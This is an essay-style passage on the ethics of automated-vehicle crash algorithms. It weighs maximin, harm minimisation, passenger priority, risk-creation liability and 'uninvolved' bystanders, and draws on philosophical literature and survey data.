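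A weighted lottery is one such procedure. Each of the five people would get one ticket, and the car would protect the side whose ticket was drawn. It would swerve 80% of the time, giving the passenger a 21% chance of survival and each pedestrian 80%. Expected deaths would be about 1.6, far below the coin's 2.42 but still about half a death more than if the car always swerved. The lottery gives the passenger a real chance, but it does so through extra expected deaths among people who also had interests. Whether that is worth it depends on how much having had a chance matters if the person dies anyway. If a rule will apply to thousands of strangers, I expect most of them would prefer the one that gives them better odds of staying alive.

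### Protecting whoever would be worst off

Leben's collision algorithm takes the third approach. According to Rawls, people behind the veil would choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Leben applied it to cars in a 2017 article, which Philosophical Disquisitions sets out in three steps:

1. For each action, find the lowest chance of survival that it gives anyone. Here it is 5% for slowing down and 1% for swerving.
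2. Choose the action for which this lowest chance is highest, so the car slows down.
3. If actions tie, set the tied value aside and compare the next-lowest chances. If they tie all the way through, choose at random.

The number of pedestrians doesn't affect the result. With forty of them in the road, the car would still slow down, and about 38 people would die instead of one or two. But if the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve, so a difference of four percentage points can determine who lives.

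Leben later let the number of people harmed count, but only to break ties. Under his 2017 procedure, if everyone struck had the same 5% chance of survival, the car would choose at random between hitting four people and hitting one. *Ethics for Robots* uses a method called leximin, which sets aside only one instance of a tied value at a time. Once one 5% is set aside from each option, the car compares a second pedestrian's 5% with the 99% of somebody who would escape if it hit the one, and spares the four. Leben limits numbers to ties because he thinks that otherwise the happiness of many could outweigh the suffering of one.

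The result in the original case is hard to accept. Leben replies that it looks less strange to someone who has really imagined not knowing her place, and that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply proves little, since some results are much worse than others. The first seems to get the psychology backwards, because the less a person knows about her place among the five, the more reason she has to prefer a 21% chance of death to a 76% one.

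Keeling's *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues that the algorithm violates a standard assumption about rational choice. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, there should be some small enough chance of C that she would accept to get A instead of B. People accept a small risk of death in this way whenever they cross a road to buy milk. The algorithm's maximin rule forbids such trades, because the slightest worsening of the worst prospect outweighs any improvement elsewhere.

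Keeling also questions what the algorithm is distributing. Rawls was concerned with primary goods, the things people want whatever their plans in life. Survival is surely one of them, but it is less clear that a *chance* of survival is. After the crash, each person is either alive or dead. If it were certain that slowing down would kill the four and swerving would kill the one, the car would save the four under leximin. Leximin leads the car to hit them here only because the outcomes are uncertain.

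If chances do matter in their own right, Leben's car shouldn't always slow down either, because it could choose at random from the start. If it slowed down 51% of the time and swerved 49%, each of the five would have about a 51% chance of survival, and the worst-off person's chance would rise from 5% to 51%. Consistently caring about the worst-off person's chance therefore leads back to something very close to Taurek's coin toss.

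Applying maximin one crash at a time raises a further difficulty. *Towards Just AI Systems*, an online essay that criticises Leben among others, argues that satisfying Rawls's principle in each separate system does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. Suppose a woman lives beside a dangerous junction where cars must repeatedly impose either a 10% risk of harm on her or an 11% risk on a passenger, a different one each time. Maximin puts the risk on her every time. After five incidents, her chance of having escaped harm is only 59%, while no passenger has borne any of the risk. Minimising the total risk would have the same result, but nobody defends that rule as a way of protecting the worst off.

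The dispute over the veil is much older than automated cars. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that Rawls had failed to offer a workable alternative to utilitarianism. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone, as in the last column of the table, and so picks the option with the lowest average harm. Rawls's choosers cannot estimate these chances. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that they still wouldn't choose maximin. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, derives an intermediate view that gives extra importance to the worse off without ignoring everyone else.

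Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that neither side has made a technical mistake, because each models a different moral ideal. That may be right about the basic institutions of a society, which were Rawls's subject, but Harsanyi's assumption seems to fit cars better. *Avoiding Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* questions whether choosers could always learn how many people would occupy each position, but traffic surveys give a fair idea of how many people walk, cycle and ride. Ignoring these figures would need a special reason. Without one, the veil supports minimising total harm, which is also the result of setting every weight to 1 in the formula for a score.

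### Who created the danger

In Bradley's version of Taurek's problem, the people in danger are all strangers to the rescuer, equally deserving, and not responsible for the danger. These conditions often don't hold on the road. The cyclist in the earlier example swerved into the lane, yet a car with equal weights puts 7 points of danger on a passenger who did nothing wrong. If the four pedestrians had run into the road for a dare, the car would still swerve and almost certainly kill its passenger. The larger the reckless group, the more readily the car would sacrifice its passenger.

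Counting everyone's harm equally also leaves out who owes what to whom. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car must expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other road users from an equal or greater one. With equal weights, it must do so whenever this lowers the total expected harm. It would drive into the path of a runaway lorry to shield a cyclist, even if neither the car nor its passenger had anything to do with the danger. The passenger paid for a journey but would become a rescuer without agreeing to it. The law of the sea requires less of a ship's captain, who has no duty to rescue strangers if doing so would seriously endanger the people aboard.

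A defender of equal weights can reply that these facts matter after the crash, when courts and insurers decide who pays. The car has a fraction of a second to judge the cyclist, who may have swerved to avoid a pothole or an opening door, while an investigator can take months and hear witnesses, and mistakes can be corrected on appeal. Careless cycling might normally lead to a fine, but a car that discounted the cyclist's injuries would impose a physical penalty without a hearing. Liability rules can also divide the blame in proportion and require the cyclist or an insurer to compensate the passenger.

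This answer about blame works in most cases, especially for injuries that heal and losses that money can replace. It works badly for deaths, since no payment reaches the person who died, and a reckless cyclist may have neither insurance nor savings. It also doesn't explain why fault should be irrelevant when two options cause the same total harm. If the car could identify with certainty the one person who had caused the danger, letting that person bear the harm would not increase the total. The defender then has to argue that cars will seldom be able to identify that person with enough certainty, which is a claim about sensors and evidence rather than justice.

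The reply is much weaker for special obligations. A babysitter who leaves a child in danger to help two strangers' children doesn't settle the matter by paying the parents afterwards. If a company breaks a promise to take special care of its passengers, compensation can make up for some of the damage, but the company owed them that care during the journey.

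## The view that a car owes more to its passengers

People who would give passengers extra weight usually offer one of three reasons. A company that carries people has taken on a duty to look after them. A car can protect the people inside it more reliably than it can protect anyone outside. And if cars might sacrifice their passengers, people may refuse them and go on driving themselves, which would kill more people. These reasons are independent and support different amounts of priority.

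### What a carrier owes

Someone who gets into an automated taxi gives up the ability to brake or to refuse a risky overtake. The company has also taken her fare on the understanding that it will drive well on her behalf. It therefore has a special obligation to her, much as a ship's captain has to the people aboard.

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton suggest that software could reflect such a role by varying the weights a car uses to score its options according to the vehicle's job. An automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would. An automated ambulance might leave a wider margin around pedestrians, so a role can also bring duties to people outside the vehicle.

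Giving passengers a comfortable ride is very different from protecting them from injury. A taxi that takes bends gently usually does strangers no harm, and nobody needs a theory of special obligations to approve of it. In an emergency, though, keeping passengers comfortable can endanger other people. From 30 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 30 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13. A chauffeur who braked gently with a cyclist 20 metres ahead would be doing the job badly, because the car could hit the cyclist.

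It is harder to say what the company may do to other people for its passenger's sake. A bodyguard may step between her client and a gunman, but she may not pull a passer-by between them. Likewise, a taxi company may buy better airbags or choose a slower, safer route, but this does not imply that it may move danger from its passenger to a stranger.

A weight can't capture that distinction. In the cyclist example, a passenger weight of 1.5 makes the car brake in its lane, and the company could say it merely declined to injure its passenger to spare someone who swerved in front of her. Now suppose a lorry pulls out instead, while the cyclist is riding properly in the next lane. Braking gives the passenger 10 points of danger and the cyclist none. Swerving gives the passenger 1 point and the cyclist 12. With equal weights the car brakes, since 10 is less than 13. With a passenger weight of 1.5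 the totals are 15 and 13.5, so the car swerves towards a cyclist who was in no danger until then.

A designer could add a rule that the extra weight never justifies a manoeuvre that endangers someone outside the car more than carrying straight on would. This rules out the swerve but still lets the car brake in the original example. However, it treats the danger of carrying straight on as if the car did not create it. The ship's captain didn't put the swimmers in the sea, whereas the taxi itself is about to hit the cyclist. The cyclist was not a party to the company's promise, and it is hard to see how a promise between two people could reduce the care that either owes to a third whom they endanger.

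So the argument from role is most convincing when the danger comes from something other than the car. It explains why a taxi need not drive into the path of a runaway lorry to shield a cyclist, which giving equal weight to passengers and others could require. It also fits taxis better than private cars, because the manufacturer of a private car has sold a machine and has not agreed to carry anyone.

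### Saving the person the car is sure of

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance systems and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, gave an interview at the Paris motor show. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) reported that the company's future automated cars would put their passengers first. Von Hugo explained that a car could sacrifice itself for people outside, but the situation would be so complex that nobody could tell what would happen to those people afterwards, "so you save the ones you know you can save".

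The American magazine *Car and Driver* carried the remarks on 7 October, according to Motor Authority. Its report did not independently confirm them, since WGBH (2016) names the same Michael Taylor as the magazine's reporter. Other outlets reported the remarks in stronger terms. The motoring site Driving used the headline *Mercedes says self-driving cars will save occupants at all costs*, although the remarks it quoted do not include "at all costs". A company spokesman told Driving that the ethical question still needed thorough discussion and that Mercedes was concentrating on preventing such situations.

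Daimler, the parent company, then denied the story. In a statement reprinted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, it said that a publication had misquoted the company and that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids a decision for one person and against another. The episode is therefore good evidence that a senior engineer found the argument natural, but it is poor evidence of how anyone programmed a Mercedes. The denial also leaves open what the car should do, because it must still either brake or steer even if it may not weigh lives.

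Von Hugo's argument concerns probability, which a car's score already includes. In the cyclist example, steering into the barrier scores 9 and braking scores 11. Suppose the spared cyclist might then wobble into the path of a van, which adds 3 points to the score for steering. Steering now scores 12, so the car brakes, even though every weight is still 1. If the car has properly estimated what happens to people afterwards, an extra weight for the passenger would count the same uncertainty twice.

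Perhaps von Hugo meant the stronger claim that a certain rescue should come before an uncertain one. Taylor presented the remarks as applying even to a choice between one passenger and ten pedestrians. If the car can either save its passenger for certain or give each of ten doomed pedestrians some chance of survival, the second option saves more people on average once that chance is above 10%. A fleet that always chose the certain rescue would lose many lives it could have saved.

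Knowing more about what happens inside the car can also be a reason not to favor the passenger. Manufacturers crash-test their own vehicles, so they may know that a belted passenger will almost certainly survive hitting a wall at 25 mph. Gerdes and Thornton point out that sensors may miss a pedestrian's posture or orientation, which makes detailed calculations about people outside the car questionable. This uncertainty is a reason for the car to keep well away from pedestrians.

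### Praising one car and buying another

According to Fortune (2016), the policy attributed to Mercedes made commercial sense, since a car that put its passengers first would seemingly be easier to sell. The evidence came from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), which *Science* published the following year. Between June and November 2015, they ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans, recruited for 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

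In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer for the most moral programming was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian. If both lives count equally, neither outcome is better in that case, so the low figure may reflect a mild preference for passengers or just a reluctance to have the car swerve.

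People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for a car they would buy.

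People also did not want governments to require cars to minimise casualties. In the last survey, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a car, with a median of 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might delay a safer technology and cause more deaths than it prevented.

Invented figures show how strong this argument would be if the answers predicted behaviour. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year. Replacing every car would reduce this to 100 deaths if the new cars minimised harm, or 110 if they put passengers first. If 30% of drivers would switch to harm-minimising cars and 50% to passenger-first ones, there would be 730 deaths with the first kind and 555 with the second. Putting passengers first adds at most 10 deaths a year, while each percentage point of drivers who refuse to switch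 adds about 9. Even someone who valued everyone's life equally would then have to choose the passenger-first cars.

But the answers date from 2015, when hardly any respondent could have ridden in an automated car. The scenarios contained no uncertainty, so respondents were picturing their own certain deaths rather than a slightly different chance of dying. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected early public feeling about a new issue and might not last.

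A later survey gives the adoption argument much less support. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, questioned 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. When participants could choose a program for their own car, 23% of the British and 16% of the Japanese chose the one that always saves occupants. The most popular program among the British was the one that saves the most people (46%), and among the Japanese it was the one that saves pedestrians (57%), though the answers shifted when participants imagined relatives in the car or on foot. The survey also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to buy a car if every car had to have the same program.

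| Program in every car | Britain, mean | Japan, mean |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the most people | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Save the pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

A law that put passengers first would apparently attract no more buyers than one that minimised deaths. A separate exercise involving car prices gave a similar result. On average, British participants treated a change from saving the most people to saving the occupants as equivalent to paying about £3,170 more, and Japanese participants about £6,470 more. But a sizeable minority of the British participants, 65 people, preferred the occupant-first car.

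Both sets of surveys concern buying a car. Someone who hails a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, buys only one journey. Her alternative may be a taxi with a human driver, and she doesn't know whom he would save in a crash. She may be reluctant to own a car that might sacrifice her child but still be willing to ride in one across town. The argument from adoption therefore needs evidence about riders before it can be applied to robotaxis. The argument from role applies fully, because the company has actually agreed to carry the passenger.

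### When every owner chooses

One way to keep buyers is to let them choose how far the car favours the people in it over others. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed a control for this, which they called an "ethical knob". Gogoll and Müller argue instead for a mandatory ethics setting that is the same in every car. They say free choice would leave people in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

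Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each is equally likely to occupy any place. If a crash must kill everyone in one car, cars that minimise deaths sacrifice the person travelling alone. If each car instead prioritises its own passengers, and both are equally likely to lose them, 1.5 people die on average. Each person's chance of death rises from one in three to one in two.

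The mixed cases need an extra assumption. Let a harm-minimising car give way only when it carries fewer people, let a selfish car never give way, and let chance decide when neither does. Johanna, the driver in Gogoll and Müller's story, then faces these chances of dying in such a crash:

| Johanna's setting | Other car minimises deaths | Other car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
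| Selfish | 17% | 50% |

Johanna lowers her risk by about 17 percentage points if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever the other car does. Everyone else can work this out too, so everyone chooses that setting and faces a 50% risk. A law that fixed the setting at "minimise deaths" would lower everyone's risk to 33%.

This is a strong argument against leaving the choice to owners, but it assumes people don't know where they will sit. A commuter who always drives alone dies in every such crash under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars are selfish. Families who always travel together gain as much as she loses. The game also leaves out people without a car. Owners have a reason to agree on restraint because other owners' settings can hurt them, but cyclists have no settings that could hurt owners. Owners who never cycle could therefore agree to treat one another equally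 and put every owner ahead of cyclists, at no loss to any of them.

Takaguchi and colleagues defend letting people choose the setting, at least at first. One of their suggestions is to introduce a mandatory setting once automated cars have largely replaced human-driven ones. They expect choice to bring the most automated cars onto the road, and they infer this from the drop in the table between the first row and the others. However, participants gave the figure in the first row before hearing about any of the programs, so some of the drop may come from learning that a car might let them die. The survey also didn't ask how likely people were to buy a car with a knob.

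If people set the knob as they told the survey they would, only a minority of cars would be selfish, but those cars would still increase the risk to others. Suppose 23% of other cars were selfish, the figure for Britain, and the rest minimised deaths. If Johanna chose the cooperative setting, her risk would be about 41%, partly because of other people's selfish choices.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. But a car without one must still respond when a cyclist swerves into its lane, and its ordinary driving software will favour somebody, perhaps without anyone having noticed.

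### Safety for those who can pay

Even a policy that got many more automated cars onto the road could divide the benefit unfairly. Berkey expects the cars to be a luxury at first. If they prioritize their occupants while sharing the road with human-driven vehicles, wealthier people will shift danger onto people who can't afford to switch. He proposes that manufacturers spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason, and it takes priority over spreading risk equally when the two conflict.

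In one of his cases, the driver of a small car carrying one passenger swerves to avoid an animal and stops across a country road. An automated SUV can't stop in time. It could hit a concrete wall, which gives its occupant a 30% risk of serious injury and a 2% risk of death. Or it could cross the other lane to the far shoulder, where its occupant would most likely be unhurt, but this would probably make an oncoming truck swerve. If the SUV crosses, there is a 70% chance that the truck hits the stopped car and, if it does, a 90% chance that both people inside die. Crossing leads to about 1.3 expected deaths, against 0.02 for hitting the wall. Yet the SUV might never touch another vehicle, so it would look very safe if judged by the number of collisions it was in.

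Manufacturers could answer that they already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and make crashes worse for everyone else, and that few people think this wrong. Berkey replies that it is troubling, and that people overlook it because making a product safer for its buyer seldom endangers anybody else. He also considers the adoption argument, and would accept partial cars if the only alternative were no automated cars, since partial ones would still reduce everyone's risk. But he doubts that these are the only options, because manufacturers could explain to buyers that an impartial automated car is far safer for them than driving themselves. The British and Japanese answers give him some support.

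Berkey's conclusion about companies is oddly limited. Each has a duty not to be the first to sell a car that systematically prioritizes its occupants. Once one company has broken this duty, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because holding back would no longer change who bears the risk. That gives every manufacturer a motive to believe that a rival has already sold such a car, which outsiders can rarely check. He would prefer a law to leaving the matter to companies.

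Someone who still wants to favour passengers can start by giving up the large weights. In Berkey's other case, an automated car with one occupant rounds a bend on a cliffside road and finds a bus in its lane. If the car stays in its lane, the bus will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has a 10% chance of dying. If only deaths matter, the car would have to weight its occupant's life at more than about 280 times anyone else's to stay in its lane. At a weight of 1.5 it would hit the wall, so the case doesn't count against a modest preference.

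The defender can also use a concession from Berkey, who thinks that if automated cars were as affordable as ordinary ones, their users would have a legitimate claim to some priority over people who went on driving, because they had chosen the vehicle that endangers others less. The objection from wealth would therefore weaken as automated rides became cheaper, and a small extra weight for passengers over the occupants of human-driven cars might then be fair. But a cyclist endangers others less than any car does, so the same reasoning would give the cyclist priority over the passenger.

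## The view that people outside the car come first

On one view, when somebody has to bear the danger from an automated car, more of it should fall on the passenger than on a pedestrian. The passenger chose the trip and set a heavy, fast machine moving among other people, and the pedestrian did neither.

The view changes the car's choice only where equal weights would leave the danger with the person outside. In the cyclist example, a car with equal weights already steers into the barrier, so extra weight for the cyclist changes nothing. Suppose a tyre bursts and the car veers towards a pedestrian on the pavement. Carrying on gives the pedestrian 8 points of danger and the passenger 1, while steering into a wall gives the pedestrian 1 and the passenger 10. With equal weights the car carries on, because the total danger is 9 points rather than 11. It steers into the wall only if the pedestrian's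 weight is more than 9/7, or about 1.29, times the passenger's.

### Who gains from the risk and who agreed to it

According to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, each of us has a right not to be put in danger by others, and the difficulty is to say what overrides it. A larger benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained more than the neighbours lost. But requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict. Hansson gains nothing from strangers' driving in Stockholm, so that rule would let him veto all of it.

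Hansson therefore looks at exchanges of risk. I accept the risk from your driving because you accept the risk from mine, and the neighbours of one factory use the products of another. Such an exchange can still be unfair, for instance if one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society. His final rule permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

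People who drive among other drivers can easily meet this condition. Someone who never rides in a car gets less from the exchange, though her groceries and any ambulance she needs still come by road. She may have a fair complaint about the system, but that doesn't mean she should be the one spared in every crash, and a lower speed limit on her street might help her more.

One of Hansson's own cases also gives a reason not to put too much danger on a single passenger. A gas leak threatens a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him. A passenger whose car drives her into a wall to remove tiny risks from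 many passers-by could object for the same reason as the repairman.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The pedestrian only bears the risk, while the passenger bears it and benefits. The company that sells the car benefits and decides, but its managers are not in the crash. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, applies to cars a set of questions that Hansson has proposed for such cases. One is whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure to the risk. The company does, and moving an injury from the pedestrian to the passenger doesn't change that.

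Consent gives less reason to favour the pedestrian than it first seems to. The passenger accepted the ordinary dangers of a car journey, but few people who hail a taxi mean to accept being driven into a wall to save a stranger. Her consent would cover that only if the company had told her its rule. The pedestrian didn't consent to any of the risk, but Hansson points out that if everyone's actual consent were necessary, any resident could block every car and every coal fire in town.

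The distinction between accepted and imposed danger also applies to AI assistants. An experienced climber who asks a chatbot to help plan a solo winter route accepts the danger herself. Someone who wants to take beginners up the same route without telling them how dangerous it is would impose that danger on them. A rule could let the assistant help the climber and refuse the other request. This problem is easier than the car's, because the assistant can decline or give a warning, whereas a car about to crash will endanger someone whatever it does. However, the assistant has to rely on what the user says about who will be on the mountain.

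### Creating the danger

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, bases the passenger's larger share on having helped to create the danger. He borrows the idea of liability from the ethics of self-defence. A person is liable to a harm if something she did means that she no longer has a right against it. She need not deserve the harm or be to blame for anything. On Kauppinen's account, someone is liable in a crash if she meets three conditions:

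1. She could have known that her action carried a real risk of creating a situation in which somebody must face danger.
2. She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
3. She acted voluntarily.

In Kauppinen's main example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good order, and it has never hurt anyone. Then freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or take Jerry into a ravine, and either way the person in danger will probably die. Jerry knew that cars occasionally go wrong and chose to travel in one anyway, so he is slightly liable. Janey isn't, because there was only a negligible chance that sunbathing in a park would lead to such a choice. Kauppinen concludes that the programmer, who has no special duty to either of them, should direct the danger towards Jerry.

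He allows that a human driver in Jerry's position might be permitted to save herself, since morality may not require people to give up their own lives. But the programmer isn't giving up their own life, so they don't have this excuse. The rule also places little burden on Jerry when he buys the car, because it adds only a minute chance that he will die.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that users bear this responsibility, because a user whose car crashes did only what every other user did and was unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck clears Jerry of blame but not of liability, which concerns who should bear an unavoidable harm. This is a good answer if Jerry and Janey are the only candidates, but it is less satisfying when we consider the thousands of other users who took the same risk and bear none of the harm.

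Kauppinen suggests that because Jerry's liability is low, the car could draw lots, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. Weighting harm to Janey more heavily can't produce this result, because when the two dangers are equal, the car would send Jerry into the ravine every time, whether the weight was 1.01 or 100. With the lottery, a small difference in liability makes only a modest difference to each person's chances. The lottery causes no additional deaths as long as the dangers are equal, but if there were two sunbathers, the car would sometimes kill two people to spare one.

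### When the person outside is at fault

The same reasoning can count against people outside the car. In another of Kauppinen's cases, three students race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or swerve onto a footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not swerve, even though swerving would endanger one person instead of three. If the three were marathon runners whom a misleading sign had sent off a closed course, they would not be responsible, and the driver should swerve to save the larger number.

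A responsibility discount quantifies this idea. In the cyclist example, the cyclist's weight is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the discount for swerving into the lane. Braking scores 1 + 10(1 − *d*) and steering scores 8 + (1 − *d*). Braking has the lower score when 9(1 − *d*) < 7, so the choice changes from steering to braking once *d* is above 2/9, about 0.22. Sparing Sven requires a much larger discount, more than 2/3 if everyone hit has the same chance of dying, because each student's weight must then be below 1/3.

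Harm to the passenger may also deserve a discount, *e*, because the passenger put the car on the road. Braking then wins only when the cyclist's discount, *d*, is above 2/9 + 7*e*/9. If *e* is 0.1, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.22 to 0.30. Someone who thinks riding in a car and swerving without looking make people equally responsible for the harm would discount both people by the same amount, and the car would steer into the barrier, just as it would without discounts.

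Kauppinen gives his principle that danger should go to the liable precedence over minimising harm, rather than multiplying harms by a weight. Adding more reckless students therefore wouldn't change the driver's duty until the deaths amounted to something like a catastrophe. Disregarding the number of people harmed up to that point is the usual defect of a precedence order. One reason to prefer a discount is that the number always counts. A planner developed at the Technical University of Munich includes a term for responsibility.

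To apply a discount, the car must also judge why someone is in its way, since a cyclist who swerved around a pothole may not meet Kauppinen's second condition. A truck driver can recognise drunken students or marathon runners at a glance, but Kauppinen doubts that cars will be able to in the near future. He suggests that people might have to take over the driving where such judgements are needed, even if this leads to more crashes.

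People inside the car would have to take over well before any emergency. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator study in which no participant kept the car on the road when the system failed just before a curve and left two seconds to react. A robotaxi may also have nobody aboard who can drive.

However, the car can identify its own passengers, so a manufacturer could easily apply the passenger's discount and leave out the cyclist's. Suppose a reckless cyclist deserves a discount of 0.5 and the passenger one of 0.1. With both discounts, braking scores 5.9 and steering 7.7, so the car brakes. With only the passenger's discount, the scores are 10.9 and 8.2, so the car steers an innocent passenger into the barrier to spare a reckless cyclist. This is the wrong result by Kauppinen's own standard. When the car can't determine whether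 people outside are at fault, it may be fairer to leave out both discounts.

### Who is involved in the crash

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) defend a narrower priority. They would forbid a car from bringing "uninvolved" people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths, and would minimise harm among everyone else. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving also gave uninvolved parties special protection.

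They object to the argument from the veil of ignorance, in which we choose the rule that would give a person the best odds if she didn't know her place in the crash. The same reasoning supports John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a healthy person, picked at random, whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. The lottery would improve everyone's chance of survival, yet it seems plainly unacceptable. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because it shows that better odds for everybody don't always justify killing someone.

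Philippa Foot explains this by saying that a person's negative right not to be harmed outranks other people's positive right to be helped. But she did not apply this to the driver of a runaway trolley. She reasoned that he kills someone whichever track he takes, so he should kill as few people as possible. Hübner and White reply that a car's designer is arguably more like a bystander who finds the trolley already running and can pull a switch. The comparison is strained, because the designer's company built the car and sold it for use among pedestrians.

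They also offer an explanation that avoids this problem. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined five railway workers who had received warnings and extra pay for the danger of their track, and a picnicker whom the mayor had invited onto another track and assured of safety. If the mayor has to send a trolley down one of the tracks, Thomson thinks he should spare the picnicker, who has the stronger claim against him. Likewise, a customer in a roadside café can expect to be safe there and hasn't chosen to enter traffic.

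"Uninvolved" therefore has two meanings. In the action sense, it describes people who would be unharmed if the car did nothing new. In the expectation sense, it describes people who have stayed out of traffic and can expect to be safe. Applied to particular people, the two often disagree:

| Person | Action sense | Expectation sense |
|---|---|---|
| Café customer beside the road | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
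| Cyclist riding properly in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Cyclist who swerves in front of the car | Involved | Involved |
| Sunbather in the path of a car out of control | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Passenger of a car about to hit a pedestrian | Uninvolved | Involved |

Hübner and White don't choose between these meanings, but the last two rows give a reason to reject the action sense. That sense would protect Jerry, who is safe if the car keeps going, and let the car hit Janey. It is also unclear what "doing nothing new" means for software that adjusts the steering many times a second.

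The expectation sense gives more plausible results, but it doesn't put everyone outside the car first. Cyclists in the road have entered traffic, and so, arguably, have pedestrians who step off the kerb, so harm minimisation applies between them and the passenger. Only people on pavements, in parks and in buildings still come first. This has a practical advantage, because other road users can more easily predict a car that never mounts the pavement than one that calculates what to do in every emergency.

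Even this right can't rule out all risk, because every car that passes a café puts the customers in some danger. Hansson, following Robert Nozick, finds nothing in theories of rights that determines how small a risk must be to be permissible. Without such a threshold, a car would not be allowed to brush the edge of an occupied pavement to save five lives, even if the people standing there had only a one-in-a-million chance of injury.

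### Counting vulnerability twice

Vulnerability is a separate argument for favoring the pedestrian, and it is easy to count twice. Suppose a pedestrian and a passenger each have a 5% chance of injury, but the pedestrian's injury would be three times as bad because nothing shields her body. If the passenger's risk is scored as 5 points, hers is 15. A designer who then gives her a weight of 3 for being vulnerable raises her score to 45, which is nine times the passenger's because her lack of protection has been counted twice.

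Suppose a pedestrian and a passenger face the same chance of the same broken leg. Anyone who would still give the pedestrian extra weight needs a reason other than the probability or severity of her injury. One such reason is that she endangers others less, but that belongs to the argument from risk creation. If a child on foot moves unpredictably, the estimated probability of injury should reflect it. If injury scales understate how long a pedestrian will take to recover, the designer should correct the severity estimate.

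The one reason that holds up for putting people outside the car first is that those who walk or cycle may have borne an unfair share of road injuries for decades. A score for a single crash can't reflect this unfairness, because it lies in how harm is distributed across many journeys. The remedy should probably also apply across many journeys, through speeds and passing distances, rather than as extra weight for these people in one emergency.

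In 2020, Bonnefon and colleagues, a group of 14 independent experts advising the European Commission, took roughly this approach. They recommended comparing each group's share of deaths and injuries with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffer disproportionately, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if that leaves other road users with less. The experts would allow such a change only with evidence that the group's ratio of harm to exposure is high, that cars can reliably detect its members, and that the change would not raise the total harm to another group above its current level.

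How a cyclist's risk compares with a driver's depends greatly on whether it is measured per hour or per kilometre. A cyclist at 15 km/h takes three times as long to travel a kilometre as a car at 45 km/h, so if their risks per hour were the same, the cyclist's risk per kilometre would be three times the driver's. The group's example counts hours, which makes the risk to slow travellers look smaller than counting kilometres would.

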